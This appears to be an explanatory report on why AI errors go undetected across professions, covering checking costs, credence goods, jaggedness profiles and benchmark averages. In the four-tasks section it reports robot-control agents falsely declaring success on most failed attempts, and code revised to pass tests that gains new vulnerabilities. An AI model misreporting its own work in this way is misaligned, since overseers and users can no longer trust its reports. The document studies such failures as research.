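Specialised tools had a similar problem in older tests. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research systems that look up documents before answering. Those rates describe earlier systems and don't show how often current ones hallucinate.

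The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions that deal with invented material. It had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the number of new cases is now falling:

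| Period in 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 462 |
| Second quarter | 435 |
| Third quarter | 376 |
| Fourth quarter, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin credits the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The latest figure may rise as he finds more decisions, so the fourth-quarter drop could be smaller than it looks.

The database can't provide a detection rate, because Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and nobody knows how many invented citations went unnoticed. Some were caught only after a decision had been issued. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's decision that relied on authorities that didn't exist, and in May Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where the database attributes invented or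 misrepresented citations to both the prosecutor and the judge.

Invented citations are also the easiest legal errors to find. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) of the Free Law Project, a non-profit that builds legal research tools, describes several that are harder to catch. The first two columns below follow Hicks's account, and the third considers what an opponent would gain:

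| Error | What catches it | Would an opponent point it out? |
|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | A free citation search | Yes |
| A real case that doesn't support the argument | Careful reading of the case | Usually |
| A case that a later court overturned | A database that tracks later decisions | Usually |
| A needless concession or a dropped argument | A lawyer who knows the client and the case | No |

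Hicks cites research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. An opponent who sees a needless concession will accept it and say nothing, so the client may lose the case without learning that there was a better argument.

Opponents in court are good at catching errors that hurt them, but they have no reason to reveal ones that help them. They also need the time and knowledge to check. Most cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, and if neither side has a lawyer, an invented citation may reach the judge unnoticed.

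### Outcomes in finance and counselling

If nobody catches an error beforehand, the result may still reveal it. If a bridge collapses, for example, something was almost certainly wrong. But in financial advice and counselling, bad results often come late and have many possible causes. The examples that follow use invented figures to show how this hides errors, not to estimate how often AI gives bad advice.

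Suppose an AI adviser recommends a mix of investments whose expected return is one percentage point a year too low for the risk involved. Over 30 years, $10,000 growing at 4% instead of 5% becomes about $32,400 instead of $43,200, so the client ends up with a quarter less. But a client who checks the account after two years will mostly see market fluctuations.

If an account's returns typically vary by 15 percentage points from year to year, the uncertainty in its average return after *n* years is about 15 ÷ √*n* points. A common rule of thumb is to rule out chance only when a difference is at least twice this uncertainty, which would take 900 years for a one-point difference. Comparing the account with a similar portfolio removes most of the market's movement. If the gap between the two varies by only three points from year to year, 36 years would be enough, but that is still too late for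 most savers.

An expert could find some of these mistakes much sooner by reading the advice and checking its reasoning than by waiting for the outcome. For example, high fees appear in the documents, and a retired client with all their savings in one company's shares is taking an obvious risk.

Errors in counselling are hard to detect because clients' outcomes also depend on other things. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many would improve anyway. Others get worse because of illness, debt or a divorce that no counsellor could have prevented. If, say, 60% of clients improve after good counselling and 50% after an AI system's flawed counselling, a client who doesn't improve can't tell whether the counselling was to blame, and one who does improve has no reason to complain.

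A large comparison could reveal the flaw. With those figures, researchers would need nearly 400 clients in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI service with thousands of clients could collect that many results quickly, while a single human counsellor might never see enough clients. But someone has to measure how clients are doing and compare the groups fairly, including clients who stopped using the service. Otherwise, a flaw that affects one client in ten could continue for years. Weak feedback, as Kahneman and Klein explained, also makes it hard for counsellors to learn from such outcomes.

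### Credence goods

Economists call a product or service a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. For example, a driver whose car works again after a repair may never know whether the mechanic needed to replace the gearbox. Much legal, medical and financial work is at least partly a credence good, because clients hire professionals for knowledge they don't have.

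The eventual outcome reveals few errors, so nearly all detection has to happen before the client acts. Competition also removes fewer bad suppliers, because customers don't know whom to avoid. A firm that checks AI's work carefully may lose business to a cheaper one that doesn't, if their documents look equally good.

Bauer argues that AI makes the problem worse by making everyone's work look good. The owner of a building can't tell from an excellent set of calculations whether the structural engineer could have caught a mistake in them. Bauer, who runs a compliance company and so has a commercial interest in the subject, cites evidence from an online freelance marketplace. After language models became available, the effect of a well-written application on whether a worker was considered fell by about two-thirds, and the application became almost useless for predicting whether the worker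 would complete the job.

Clients then have to look for other signs of quality, such as whether the supplier accepts liability for mistakes, since liability costs a careless supplier more than a careful one. In a 2011 experiment that Bauer cites, liability disciplined sellers of credence goods, but letting buyers verify what they had received did not. Liability depends, however, on someone discovering the error and proving whose fault it was, which is difficult in counselling and much financial advice.

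### Checking as the scarce resource

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu build a theory of the whole economy around this problem. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human-level abilities. They argue that the cost of producing work with AI falls quickly as computing power and knowledge accumulate, while the cost of checking it falls much more slowly because checking takes people's time and experience. As the gap widens, the ability to verify work replaces the ability to produce it as the scarce resource.

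Suppose an expert charges $500 to write a report and a second expert charges $100 to check it. If AI can write the report for $1, the total cost falls from $600 to $101, and checking makes up 99% of it. Making the AI ten times cheaper would save only another 90 cents, so the only way left to save much is to skip the check.

Suppose 2% of reports contain a serious error and a $100 check catches half of them. Each check then prevents an average of 0.01 undetected errors, so it is worthwhile if an undetected error costs more than $10,000. But if three-quarters of the harm falls on customers or the public, a firm that considers only its own losses will pay for the check only when the total harm exceeds $40,000. Between those amounts, skipping the check saves the firm money but causes a net loss to society. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting hidden damage a "Trojan Horse" externality (an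 externality is a cost that falls on other people).

They divide work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone is the dangerous one, because companies can produce a lot of work there that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues suggest that AI caught on first in chat, images and short pieces of code partly because people can judge these in seconds. Long projects that agents carry out alone are much harder to judge.

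They also expect the supply of capable checkers to shrink. Junior staff learn by doing routine work, so a firm that automates this work may have no experienced reviewers in 20 years. Senior staff turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. If its causal interpretation holds, the colonoscopy study is early evidence of a related loss.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) gives a small example of checking costs from Endor Labs' tests. It estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each, 47% less than Claude Opus 5. But the same test required roughly $7,800 of human review, because nobody could tell which fixes were secure without reading them all. Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits from this conclusion, though the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact figures.

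#### Can checking get cheaper too?

The theory's weakest assumption is that human time will keep limiting how much anyone can verify. In some fields, software has already removed most of that limit. Computers can check formal proofs that are far too long for anyone to read, such as Claude's security proofs for open-source libraries. In law, anyone can use a free search to check in seconds whether a cited case exists.

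Citation searches and formal proofs make some checks almost effortless but leave others as hard as before. A lawyer still has to judge whether a concession will hurt the client, and a company still has to judge whether it has specified the right security property. Verification will probably become easy where someone can state the requirement precisely, but remain scarce where it depends on knowing what a particular client wants or what will happen later.

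Catalini and colleagues warn against using AI to check AI, because both may have the same blind spots. Suppose one system makes errors in 2% of cases. A second system that catches 80% of them leaves undetected errors in 0.4% of cases. If the second system catches only 20% because it shares many of the first one's weaknesses, undetected errors remain in 1.6% of cases, but the organisation may believe it has two independent opinions. This could plausibly happen, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 got largely the same occupational questions right and wrong in ORQA. An AI reviewer can still be worth using if someone has measured how many real errors it catches.

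### When the expert is wrong

A human expert is not always a reliable standard either. *TheoPhysEval*, by Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and computing tools, got 49 right in a single run, for an average of less than $3 per problem.

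The researchers initially thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions. The specialists corrected these, and Astra's answer proved right in every such case. Its one remaining failure was on a problem whose solution depended on a loose reading of the wording.

Physics is a favourable field for expert checkers. The specialists chose problems with definite answers from their own areas, but they still made mistakes that nobody noticed until an AI system disagreed with them. If the researchers had trusted the answer key, they would have recorded the AI's correct answers as errors.

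As AI improves, it becomes more likely that the experts are wrong when they and the AI disagree. Suppose an AI system is wrong on 2% of problems and the experts' answer key is wrong on a different 6%. In 1,000 problems, the two will disagree on 80, and the AI will be right on 60 of those. An organisation that always sided with its experts would correct 20 errors and introduce 60 new ones. A disagreement is therefore a reason to recheck the problem rather than proof that the AI is wrong.

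Rechecking answers only when the AI and the expert disagree can miss errors they share. The physicists reduced this risk by asking for numbers that were hard to guess, so two independent calculations were unlikely to agree by chance. The calculations could still agree on a wrong answer if both relied on the same faulty formula from an earlier paper.

Resolving a disagreement also takes expert time, which can cost far more than the $3 calculation that prompted it. In physics, a careful second calculation can usually settle the disagreement, but when an experienced counsellor disagrees with an AI system about how to help a client, there may be no comparable check, and it may never become clear which was right.

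## Are the fields where AI is weakest the most dangerous?

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that AI is most dangerous in the fields where it is weakest, because some of the most serious risks come from work that AI does well and people struggle to check. An organisation therefore can't rely on the lowest benchmark scores to find its most dangerous uses of AI. Counselling still looks like a worst case, because AI may do it badly, clients can't easily tell, and bad advice can hurt them.

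The argument for a link between weakness and danger has four premises:

1. AI is weakest where results are hard to check.
2. Where results are hard to check, more errors get through.
3. The fields with hard-to-check results have high stakes.
4. People use AI in those fields anyway.

Each premise could be true on average and the conclusion could still be false. Suppose that, across professions, AI weakness has a correlation of 0.6 with difficulty of checking, and difficulty of checking has a correlation of 0.6 with stakes. The correlation between AI weakness and stakes can then lie anywhere in this range:

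0.6 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.36 ± 0.64

That is from −0.28 to 1. The high-stakes professions could be mostly ones where checking is hard but AI does fairly well.

### AI weakness and hard-to-check results

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRSI / RSI2*, sorted 22 areas of work by how people check results in practice. Their five levels, from lowest to highest, are automatic tests, simulation, reproducing a reported result, physical experiments, and expert judgement with no agreed answer. They counted 55 cases in which an AI system had improved itself by learning from its own results. Fifty-three were on the three lowest levels, and eight of the 22 areas had none. This fits the view that AI improves fastest where results are easiest to check.

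AI's current ability follows a different pattern. On exam-style questions, models scored 80.8% in economics, 72.1% in health, 70.1% in both history and philosophy, and 67.8% in law, all of which are on the top rung. Robotic manipulation, where a camera can often show whether the robot succeeded, scored only 12.8 on the same scale.

Exams overstate how well AI does practical work. In the six areas where Tan and colleagues found both exam-style and practical scores, the practical score was 35–83 points lower. The largest gap, in the humanities, is exaggerated because its practical score comes from an early-2025 model. One of the six areas was machine-learning engineering, where a computer can score the results, so AI's lower practical scores can't be only because the work is hard to check.

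Physical work is the clearest exception to the premise. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) had a language model rate 17,951 American job tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI to do them through reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body score zero, and the others score the average of eight ratings, including how objectively someone can verify the result. Computing and mathematical jobs averaged 56.1 out of 100, compared with 11.7 for installation, maintenance and repair and 7.6 for construction. Repair and construction scored low because most of the work is physical, not because the results are hard to verify. Office and administrative support came second, at 53.2, although it was the weakest group in ORQA, so a field can be easy to train AI for and still have low scores today.

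There is also a theoretical argument for a lasting link. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the shortfall from perfect reliability into two parts:

1 − best achievable reliability = resolvable gap + subjective gap

The resolvable gap comes from missing information, such as a client's budget, and closes when the user supplies it. The subjective gap remains when even a complete description doesn't settle the right answer, and a better model can't close it. But professionals face this gap too. Two good counsellors may give the same client different advice, so a limit on AI's reliability doesn't show that AI does worse than a person.

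The premise is about half right. AI improves slowly in fields where results are hard to check, but it is not consistently weakest in those fields.

### Errors that get through

The second premise is close to true by definition, at least for people who try to check. Catalini and colleagues express the cost of checking as

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

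An experienced investor may need only an afternoon to find a flaw that would take years to show up in a company's results. But experienced people charge more, and if their fees rise faster than their speed, a check by a more experienced person costs more.

Even errors that are easy to catch get through when nobody checks for them. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the chance of catching an AI error as a function of the worker's effort. The worker chooses that effort, but the institution may have much more to lose from a mistake. An analyst who won't suffer from a wrong report has little reason to recalculate its totals, even if it takes five minutes.

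People may also accept AI answers when the model's confidence is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which a model had low confidence, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Participants who saw its output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. One form of assistance, based on the model's top two answers, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. The premise tends to hold, but detection rates can also be low for work that is not hard to check.

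### Stakes and use

The third premise has the least support. Tan and colleagues' top rung includes clinical decisions and law, but also history, philosophy and classical languages, where a mistake rarely injures anyone. Some easily checked work also has very high stakes. For example, simple arithmetic can show that a drug dose is ten times too large, but the patient may die if nobody checks.

People plausibly use AI for important work they can't check, as the invented citations in court filings suggest, but most data on AI use can't show how common this is. Some indexes combine what AI can do with how much people use it, which helps in forecasting job losses but hides any use of AI where it is weak. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) measures capability and use separately for the same 19,265 tasks. The updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) draws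 on a survey of workers in 141 occupations between August 2025 and May 2026, and measures adoption as the share of workers who use generative AI at work. A counsellor who uses AI to tidy up notes therefore counts the same as one who asks it how to answer a suicidal client.

In Catalini and colleagues' theory, firms have a motive to use AI without checks because much of the damage may fall on other people. However, their runaway risk zone consists of work that is cheap to automate, which mostly means work that AI can do. Where AI is too weak to do a job cheaply, they expect firms to keep employing people. The theory therefore supports the claim that hard-to-check work is dangerous, but not the claim that the danger is greatest where AI is weakest. It supports both only when customers can't tell bad work from good, because a weak system then looks like a cheap and adequate one.

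### Four tasks compared

Single tasks are easier to place than whole professions:

| | Errors easy to detect | Errors hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| **AI strong** | Machine-checked proof | Working code with a hidden security flaw |
| **AI weak** | Visible physical repair | Counselling or strategic advice |

AI has proved famous open conjectures, and when a proof is machine-checked, the checker rejects any faulty step before anyone relies on it. The main remaining risk is that someone has asked the AI to prove the wrong statement.

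AI coding agents usually write code that works, but it often has security flaws that customers don't see. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities, with instructions that never mention security. Six leading agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5, the strongest of them, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%.

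*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) shows how such flaws survive testing. The model Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs to reassemble a network message from fragments. All three passed the public tests, but 22 of 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The instructions included a rule about overlapping fragments, but the programs never checked for overlap. The tests checked whether the programs could reassemble valid messages, not whether they rejected invalid ones. Attacks on web software written by another model, MiniMax-2.5, succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests and 42% of the time when it could revise its code until the tests passed. The researchers suggest that changing code to pass a test can introduce new vulnerabilities.

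A robot plumber would probably do poor work today, but the customer would see the leak. Visible failures can still be missed if nobody checks for them. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that control robots, Claude Code declared success in 82.1% of its failed attempts and OpenAI's Codex did so in 70.9%. The agents had mostly declared success without looking again. When a fresh AI judge saw only the final images the agents had already received, it recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, even though Codex's judge ran on the same model as Codex. Some faulty repairs are also harder to see. A badly fitted brake, for example, may look fine until the driver needs it.

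In counselling and strategic advice, errors are hard to detect, but the evidence that AI is weak is thinner. Bauer cites a 2025 study in which counselling chatbots responded unsafely in about 20% of crisis scenarios, compared with 7% for human therapists. That supports the claim that AI is weak in crises, though not necessarily in ordinary sessions or for newer systems. For business strategy, the claim is mostly a guess. The problems are badly defined and AI can't easily practise on them, but human strategists also rarely learn whether their advice was right.

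Only the bottom-right cell fits the claim that AI is most dangerous where it is weakest. Insecure code may be the larger problem, because companies produce a lot of it and the software works, which makes it look as though the AI did well.

### Strong systems and rare errors

Obvious weakness can protect people. They stop using a tool that keeps failing, or they check everything it produces. A tool that is nearly always right gets more work and less scrutiny. With invented figures:

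| | Uses | Error rate | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system | 100 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| Strong system | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 70 |

The strong system leaves far fewer undetected errors per use (0.7%, compared with 4%) but many more in total.

Some evidence suggests that visible failures make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 students, of whom 79% had come across at least one case citation that an AI system had invented. Those who had seen AI failures tended to check more, but the survey can't show whether the failures made them careful or whether careful students found more failures. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes two earlier studies in which people thought a system was less accurate if it failed at an easy task than at a hard one. Jaggedness may therefore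 act as a crude warning, because it makes even strong systems occasionally fail at simple tasks. As developers remove the simple mistakes, users could lose that warning while errors on harder questions remain.

Weak AI can make work safer if it checks people instead of replacing them. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who notices 80% of hazards and an AI system that notices 60%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 8% of hazards (0.2 × 0.4), compared with 20% for the person alone. The benefit is smaller if they tend to miss the same things, or if the person becomes less careful. If relying on the AI lowered the person's rate from 80% to 50%, there would be no benefit, because the two together would miss 20% of hazards (0.5 × 0.4).

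This objection has two limits. Weakness keeps people alert only if they can see it, and a counselling chatbot can be fluent and warm while giving bad advice. A total of undetected errors also doesn't show how many there would have been without AI. If people handling the same 10,000 cases would have left 150 undetected errors, the strong system has cut the total by more than half, even though it made all the errors that remain.

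### Reversibility and reach

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether anyone can undo it and how many people it affects. Neither follows from how hard the result is to check. Nobody can prove that an advertising slogan is bad, but a company can drop it next month. If an AI agent deletes a customer database, the mistake is easy to see, but without a backup the data are gone. A counsellor's poor judgement affects one client at a time, whereas a flaw in a widely used software library reaches every program that depends on it.

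When work is hard to check, mistakes indirectly become harder to reverse, because damage builds up before anyone discovers them. Catalini and colleagues mention Zillow Offers, a home-buying business that collapsed in 2021. Its pricing algorithm had systematically overvalued houses in a changing market, and losses accumulated unnoticed.

AI can also increase the reach of work that used to affect few people. A counsellor with a harmful habit might see a few hundred clients in a career, but a chatbot with the same habit could talk to millions. So the difference in reach between counselling and software partly reflects how people have organised the two professions, and it may not last.

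### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxi system is strong, but its failures are conspicuous. The company reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet on 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from the state's freeways.

ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) describes two of the reasons for the ban. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were trying to block Interstate 280. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but the department judged the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company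 had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas.

The safety record and the ban are compatible. An incident without a collision doesn't appear in injury statistics, and a serious weakness in rare conditions may barely change an average over all driving. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 passes a construction closure, and that Waymo's cars have ten times as many injury crashes as human drivers on those miles but 82% fewer everywhere else. They would still have 81% fewer overall.

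Road crews and police could see these failures, so the state found out quickly, but the failures still happened again. In May, Waymo had paused freeway driving in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the department pointed out that the Highway 101 incident came after earlier restrictions and corrective action. A car can also hit a worker before anyone has time to intervene, so the rate at which driving errors are caught before they do harm can still be low, even though the errors are easy to notice. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

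### Ratings for five occupations

Bauer's model of liability includes one of the few attempts to consider failure rates, verifiability and stakes together. Bauer used the ratings of these factors to study contract law, not to test whether AI is most dangerous where it is weakest.

| Occupation | AI failure rate | Verifiability | Value at stake | Basis for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 30% | 80% | €5,000 | Security flaws in older GitHub Copilot code |
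| Legal research | 25% | 50% | €12,500 | Hallucinations in 2025 tests |
| Radiology | 10% | 70% | €15,000 | None listed |
| Audit | 20% | 85% | €15,000 | Bauer's judgement |
| Social work | 35% | 25% | €40,000 | Counselling chatbots and bias in screening tools |

The table's support for the argument comes almost entirely from social work, which has the highest failure rate, the lowest verifiability and the highest stakes. Across all five occupations, the correlation between failure rate and verifiability is −0.54, but without social work it is about zero (−0.02). Excluding social work also changes the correlation between failure rate and stakes from 0.42 to −0.80, because software has a high failure rate and the lowest stakes. Five occupations are too few to establish any of these correlations.

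Verifiability in the table is also narrower than the detection rate. It is the chance that a client could later prove that a failure occurred and who was responsible. Stored scans may let a patient prove in court that a radiologist missed a tumour, even if nobody noticed the tumour in time to treat it.

The failure rates are not comparable. For software, Bauer uses Copilot studies from 2022 and 2023, which found security flaws in roughly 27–39% of the code they examined, as a stand-in for failures in general. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* shows how much the rate depends on the definition of failure. Its six agents failed on 9–26% of tasks if the code only had to work, and on 75–84% if it also had to be secure. The legal figure is the midpoint between the hallucination rates of two older research tools. For social work, Bauer starts with a 20% rate of unsafe chatbot responses in crisis scenarios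 and raises it to 35% because of documented bias in tools that screen child-protection cases. Talking to a person in crisis is a different task from assessing a family, so the social work rate, which creates the pattern, is also one of the least certain inputs. Bauer describes the parameters as indicating direction and rough size, not as estimates.

### The measurement problem

Better inputs would be hard to find, because the difficulty that hides errors from users also hides them from researchers. In a rough form,

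measured error rate = true error rate × share of errors the researchers recognise

Suppose AI is wrong in 10% of cases in one field, where researchers recognise 90% of the errors, and in 30% of cases in another, where they recognise only 20%. The measured error rates will be 9% and 6%, so the second field will look safer even though AI is wrong three times as often there.

Gaps of this size do occur. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study of code from GitHub Copilot in which an automatic scanner found the targeted security weakness in 18.46% of samples. Manual inspection of the same code found it in 73.84%, four times as many. Nobody knows what a better check would find in counselling.

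Even careful counts of AI errors may be too low. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 clinical notes by three AI scribes, products that write up doctors' consultations, and confirmed at least one failure in 177 of them (31.3%). The researchers searched the notes 12 times for possible errors, and a panel rejected about nine in ten of the candidates. The searches may have missed real errors, and the panel may have wrongly rejected others. Few of the confirmed failures appear to be false alarms, since a check of 21 upheld 20. The researchers therefore treat 31.3% as a minimum.

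Mistakes in measurement can also run the other way, as when a faulty answer key makes AI's correct answers look wrong. If the mistakes are random, they weaken any correlation between two measures:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here is the share of a measure's variation that reflects real differences between fields. If reliability is 0.5 for both AI weakness and hidden harm, a true correlation of 0.6 will appear as 0.3. Researchers would need about 85 occupations, instead of about 20, for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. In practice, the errors are probably not random, because measures are likely to be worst in the fields that matter most to the argument.

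Verifiability is hard to measure. Tan and colleagues considered using the share of each field's work that a machine could check, but found no published figure for any of their 22 areas and used the five-rung scale instead. Benchmarks don't provide these figures either, since they cover only about 5% of American job tasks and over-represent work that is easy to score.

### Data that would test the claim

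Parts of a proper test already exist. Several of these studies use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, so researchers could combine their measures of capability, trainability and use. On stakes, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) adds information on how people normally do each job and identifies responsibility for consequential outcomes as one factor that can limit the use of AI. But these sources don't measure how often AI's work is wrong in real use or how many of the errors people catch, which are the two most important measurements.

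Language models can't supply the missing numbers by rating job descriptions. In Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's study, the main model's occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those of two other models, but all three could be wrong about a job in the same way. The study also cites research in which three models agreed on only 57–73% of labels for how exposed tasks are to AI.

Researchers could measure error rates by having experts redo a sample of AI's work from many occupations without seeing the AI's answers, or by following real cases until the outcome is known. They could measure detection by planting known errors in ordinary work and counting the errors that people catch before anyone acts on them. Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake researchers already know about, but comparing two independent reviewers can partly make up for this. If one finds 30 errors, the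 other finds 20 and they have 10 in common, the estimated total is 60 (30 × 20 ÷ 10). Together they found 40, so both reviewers probably missed about 20. The true number is higher if some errors are subtle enough to fool any reviewer.

The researchers would also have to record how often people use AI for each task, how severe and reversible its errors are, how many people each one affects, and how the same work goes without AI. Counselling and financial advice would need years of follow-up. The claim would gain support if tasks with higher AI error rates also caused more undetected harm per use, and if this held after leaving out any single occupation. It would be wrong if the most harmful tasks were ones like writing code, where AI's results look good and few people catch the security errors.

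## Deciding where to deploy AI and under what checks

No study has shown which uses of AI do the most undetected harm, but organisations are already deciding where to use it. They can make better decisions by task than by profession, because two tasks in the same office can differ in how often AI gets them wrong, how many errors staff catch and how much damage a missed error does.

Take an invented housing charity that advises tenants. Its staff sort incoming messages, write letters, work out legal deadlines and advise people on whether to settle with a landlord. Before using AI for any of these, the charity needs answers to five questions:

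1. How often is the AI wrong on the charity's own cases?
2. What share of the errors would staff catch before a tenant acted on them?
3. What would a missed error cost, and could anyone undo it?
4. Could an opponent choose or shape the cases?
5. What happens to these tenants now, without AI?

Published scores help only with the first question, and even there they can mislead.

### Jaggedness profiles

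*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, suggests publishing a *jaggedness profile* for each model, which charts how far above or below people the model performs in each of a set of areas. The areas could be cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning. That list is short, but nobody has established that an AI system's results on tests of these abilities predict how well it does practical work. Practical skills, such as coding or writing, mean more to a buyer, but a full list can run to thousands. The areas could also be the tasks people give to AI, although these change over time and are known only after people have started using it.

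In each area, the model gets a score relative to a group of people, either typical adults or experts:

z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting each z-score to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one vastly superhuman result doesn't dominate the index. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. An index of zero means the model has the same z-score in every area, so a model that is equally bad at everything compared with people also gets zero.

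They illustrate the method with two older Gemini models and two tests:

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, z = 1.99 | 14.25, z = 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual reasoning) | 64.2% (22.8) | 41%, z = −1.02 | 75%, z = 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

The index fell because the newer model improved more in visual reasoning, its weaker area. But the index also depends on which tests are used. AIME has 15 questions, so full marks would give a z-score of 2.50, while full marks on ARC-AGI-1 would give 1.57. A model that got everything right on both would still have an index of 0.47.

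Limiting z-scores to a minimum of −3 can also hide how severe a weakness is. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a set of visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. The human scores were so close together that any model below about 91% would get the minimum z-score. A profile would therefore show the same result for a model that fails almost every task and one that fails one in eight.

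Morris and colleagues want profiles to help people choose between models and judge when to trust them. For example, a very persuasive model that often gets facts wrong carries different risks from one that is good at hacking and easy to talk out of its safety rules. They also suggest comparing a model's profile on benchmarks with the one its users experience. A large difference could mean users don't know how to get good results from the model, or the benchmarks don't resemble their work. They acknowledge that profiles may confuse some users, and that a product with tools can perform differently from the model alone.

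The charity could use a profile to shortlist models, but it still wouldn't know how many errors its staff would catch or how much harm the missed ones would do. A profile also doesn't explain why a model is weak in an area, which makes it hard to predict how the model will do on an untested task. As *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out, researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether a large system computes them.

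### Why an average score misleads

An average score can mislead even if every test result behind it is accurate. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) represents tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors tend to be largest in the middle of wide gaps, and users can't see where those gaps are.

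Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. Longer spans sag more, so they are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long ones. The average span under their feet is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A walker who would accept an average of up to 6 metres would therefore be wrong to trust the 5-metre figure. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. In general,

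average gap a user meets = average gap × (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. It is 0.6 for the bridge. If the known points are scattered at random, it is 1, and users meet gaps twice as long as the average.

Improving the whole model shrinks the gaps but doesn't make them more even. With twice as many pillars, the spans would be 1 and 4 metres, and the walker would still spend 80% of the time on the long ones. Fixing the worst gap helps much more than fixing a small one. Adding a pillar in the middle of an 8-metre span cuts the average span length the walker experiences on that stretch from 6.8 to 3.6 metres, while adding one in the middle of a 2-metre span cuts it only to 6.6. A benchmark that weighted every span equally would show the same improvement for both, so a developer trying to raise the score would have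 no reason to choose the better repair.

Benchmarks look too optimistic in the bridge model because it assumes that they count every gap equally while users' tasks fall evenly along the line. Real work could be easier than the benchmark, since common tasks probably appear more often in training data. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the retitled version of the paper, states more generally that an organisation does worse than the benchmark when it uses AI most for the tasks the AI handles worst. Suppose half of a benchmark is letters, with a 2% error rate, and half is deadline calculations, with a 10% error rate, for an average of 6%. An office where 90% of the work is deadlines would see errors in 9.2% of cases, and one where 90% is letters would see them in 2.8%. A buyer needs separate results for each kind of task to do this calculation, which is why Gans wants AI providers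 to publish them.

In this model, an organisation that can't tell which tasks are safe has to accept or reject the AI as a whole, and should reject it when the average error is too costly. An organisation that can tell them apart can benefit from using the AI for the safe tasks, even if it would be right to reject it for general use. Gans finds that this knowledge is most valuable when the system is unreliable or the stakes are high. People can acquire it fairly quickly for narrow, repetitive work, but slowly when the tasks vary a lot.

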